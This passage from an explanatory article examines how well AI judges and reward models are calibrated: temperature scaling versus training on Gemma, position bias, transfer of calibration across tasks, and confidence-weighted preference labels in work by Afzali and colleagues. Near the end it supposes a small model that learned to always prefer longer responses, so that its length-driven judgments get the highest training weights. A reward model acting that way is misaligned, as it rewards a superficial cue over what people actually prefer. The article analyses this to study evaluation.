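| Temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.153 | 80% | 65% |
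| Reinforcement learning | 0.088 | 0.102 | 89% | 90% |

On Gemma, temperature scaling had slightly lower calibration error than the training, which takes far more resources. But temperature scaling can't correct a judge's bias toward whichever response comes second, and the training largely removed that bias.

The votes in these tests came from another AI model, Gemini, playing randomly chosen personas. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons by human experts, where the trained Gemma model matched the majority 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4. That test checks only the winner, so it doesn't show whether the judges' probabilities match how people's votes split. Even a judge that predicted the split perfectly would measure how much people agree, not how strong their preferences are.

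A correction fitted on one kind of task may also fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 13 AI judges on eight kinds of task, including math, coding and summarization. Platt scaling fitted on one task did harm in 34% of cases when applied to another, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labeled examples from the new task. The difference in accuracy between two tasks poorly predicted failure. Most of these tasks have correct answers, and a few labels may reveal less about preferences, where people disagree. Still, the results suggest checking calibration separately for poems and medical answers before putting their reward gaps on one scale.

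Other researchers use a model's confidence to choose or weight training data. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on part of a human preference dataset and had it label the rest. A larger model trained on only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence did better than one trained on the human labels. They also weighted every pair by

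weight = 2 · (sigmoid(D) − 0.5)

where D is the small model's own reward gap. A gap of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.24 and a gap of 3 gets 0.91.

Afzali and colleagues call this weight, which lies between 0 and 1, well calibrated, but it is calibrated only if it matches how often the small model is right. If overconfidence inflated all the small model's gaps 2.1 times, the two weights would be 0.48 and nearly 1, so the clearer pair would count only twice as much as the closer one instead of almost four times. If the small model had learned to always prefer longer responses, the pairs it judged by length would get the highest weights.

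The evaluation doesn't test for this. It measures how often another reward model scores the trained model's response above the one the same model gave before preference training. Each result comes from a single run. Better scores show that confident labels are useful for training, but not that the small model's confidence measures how strongly people prefer one response to another.
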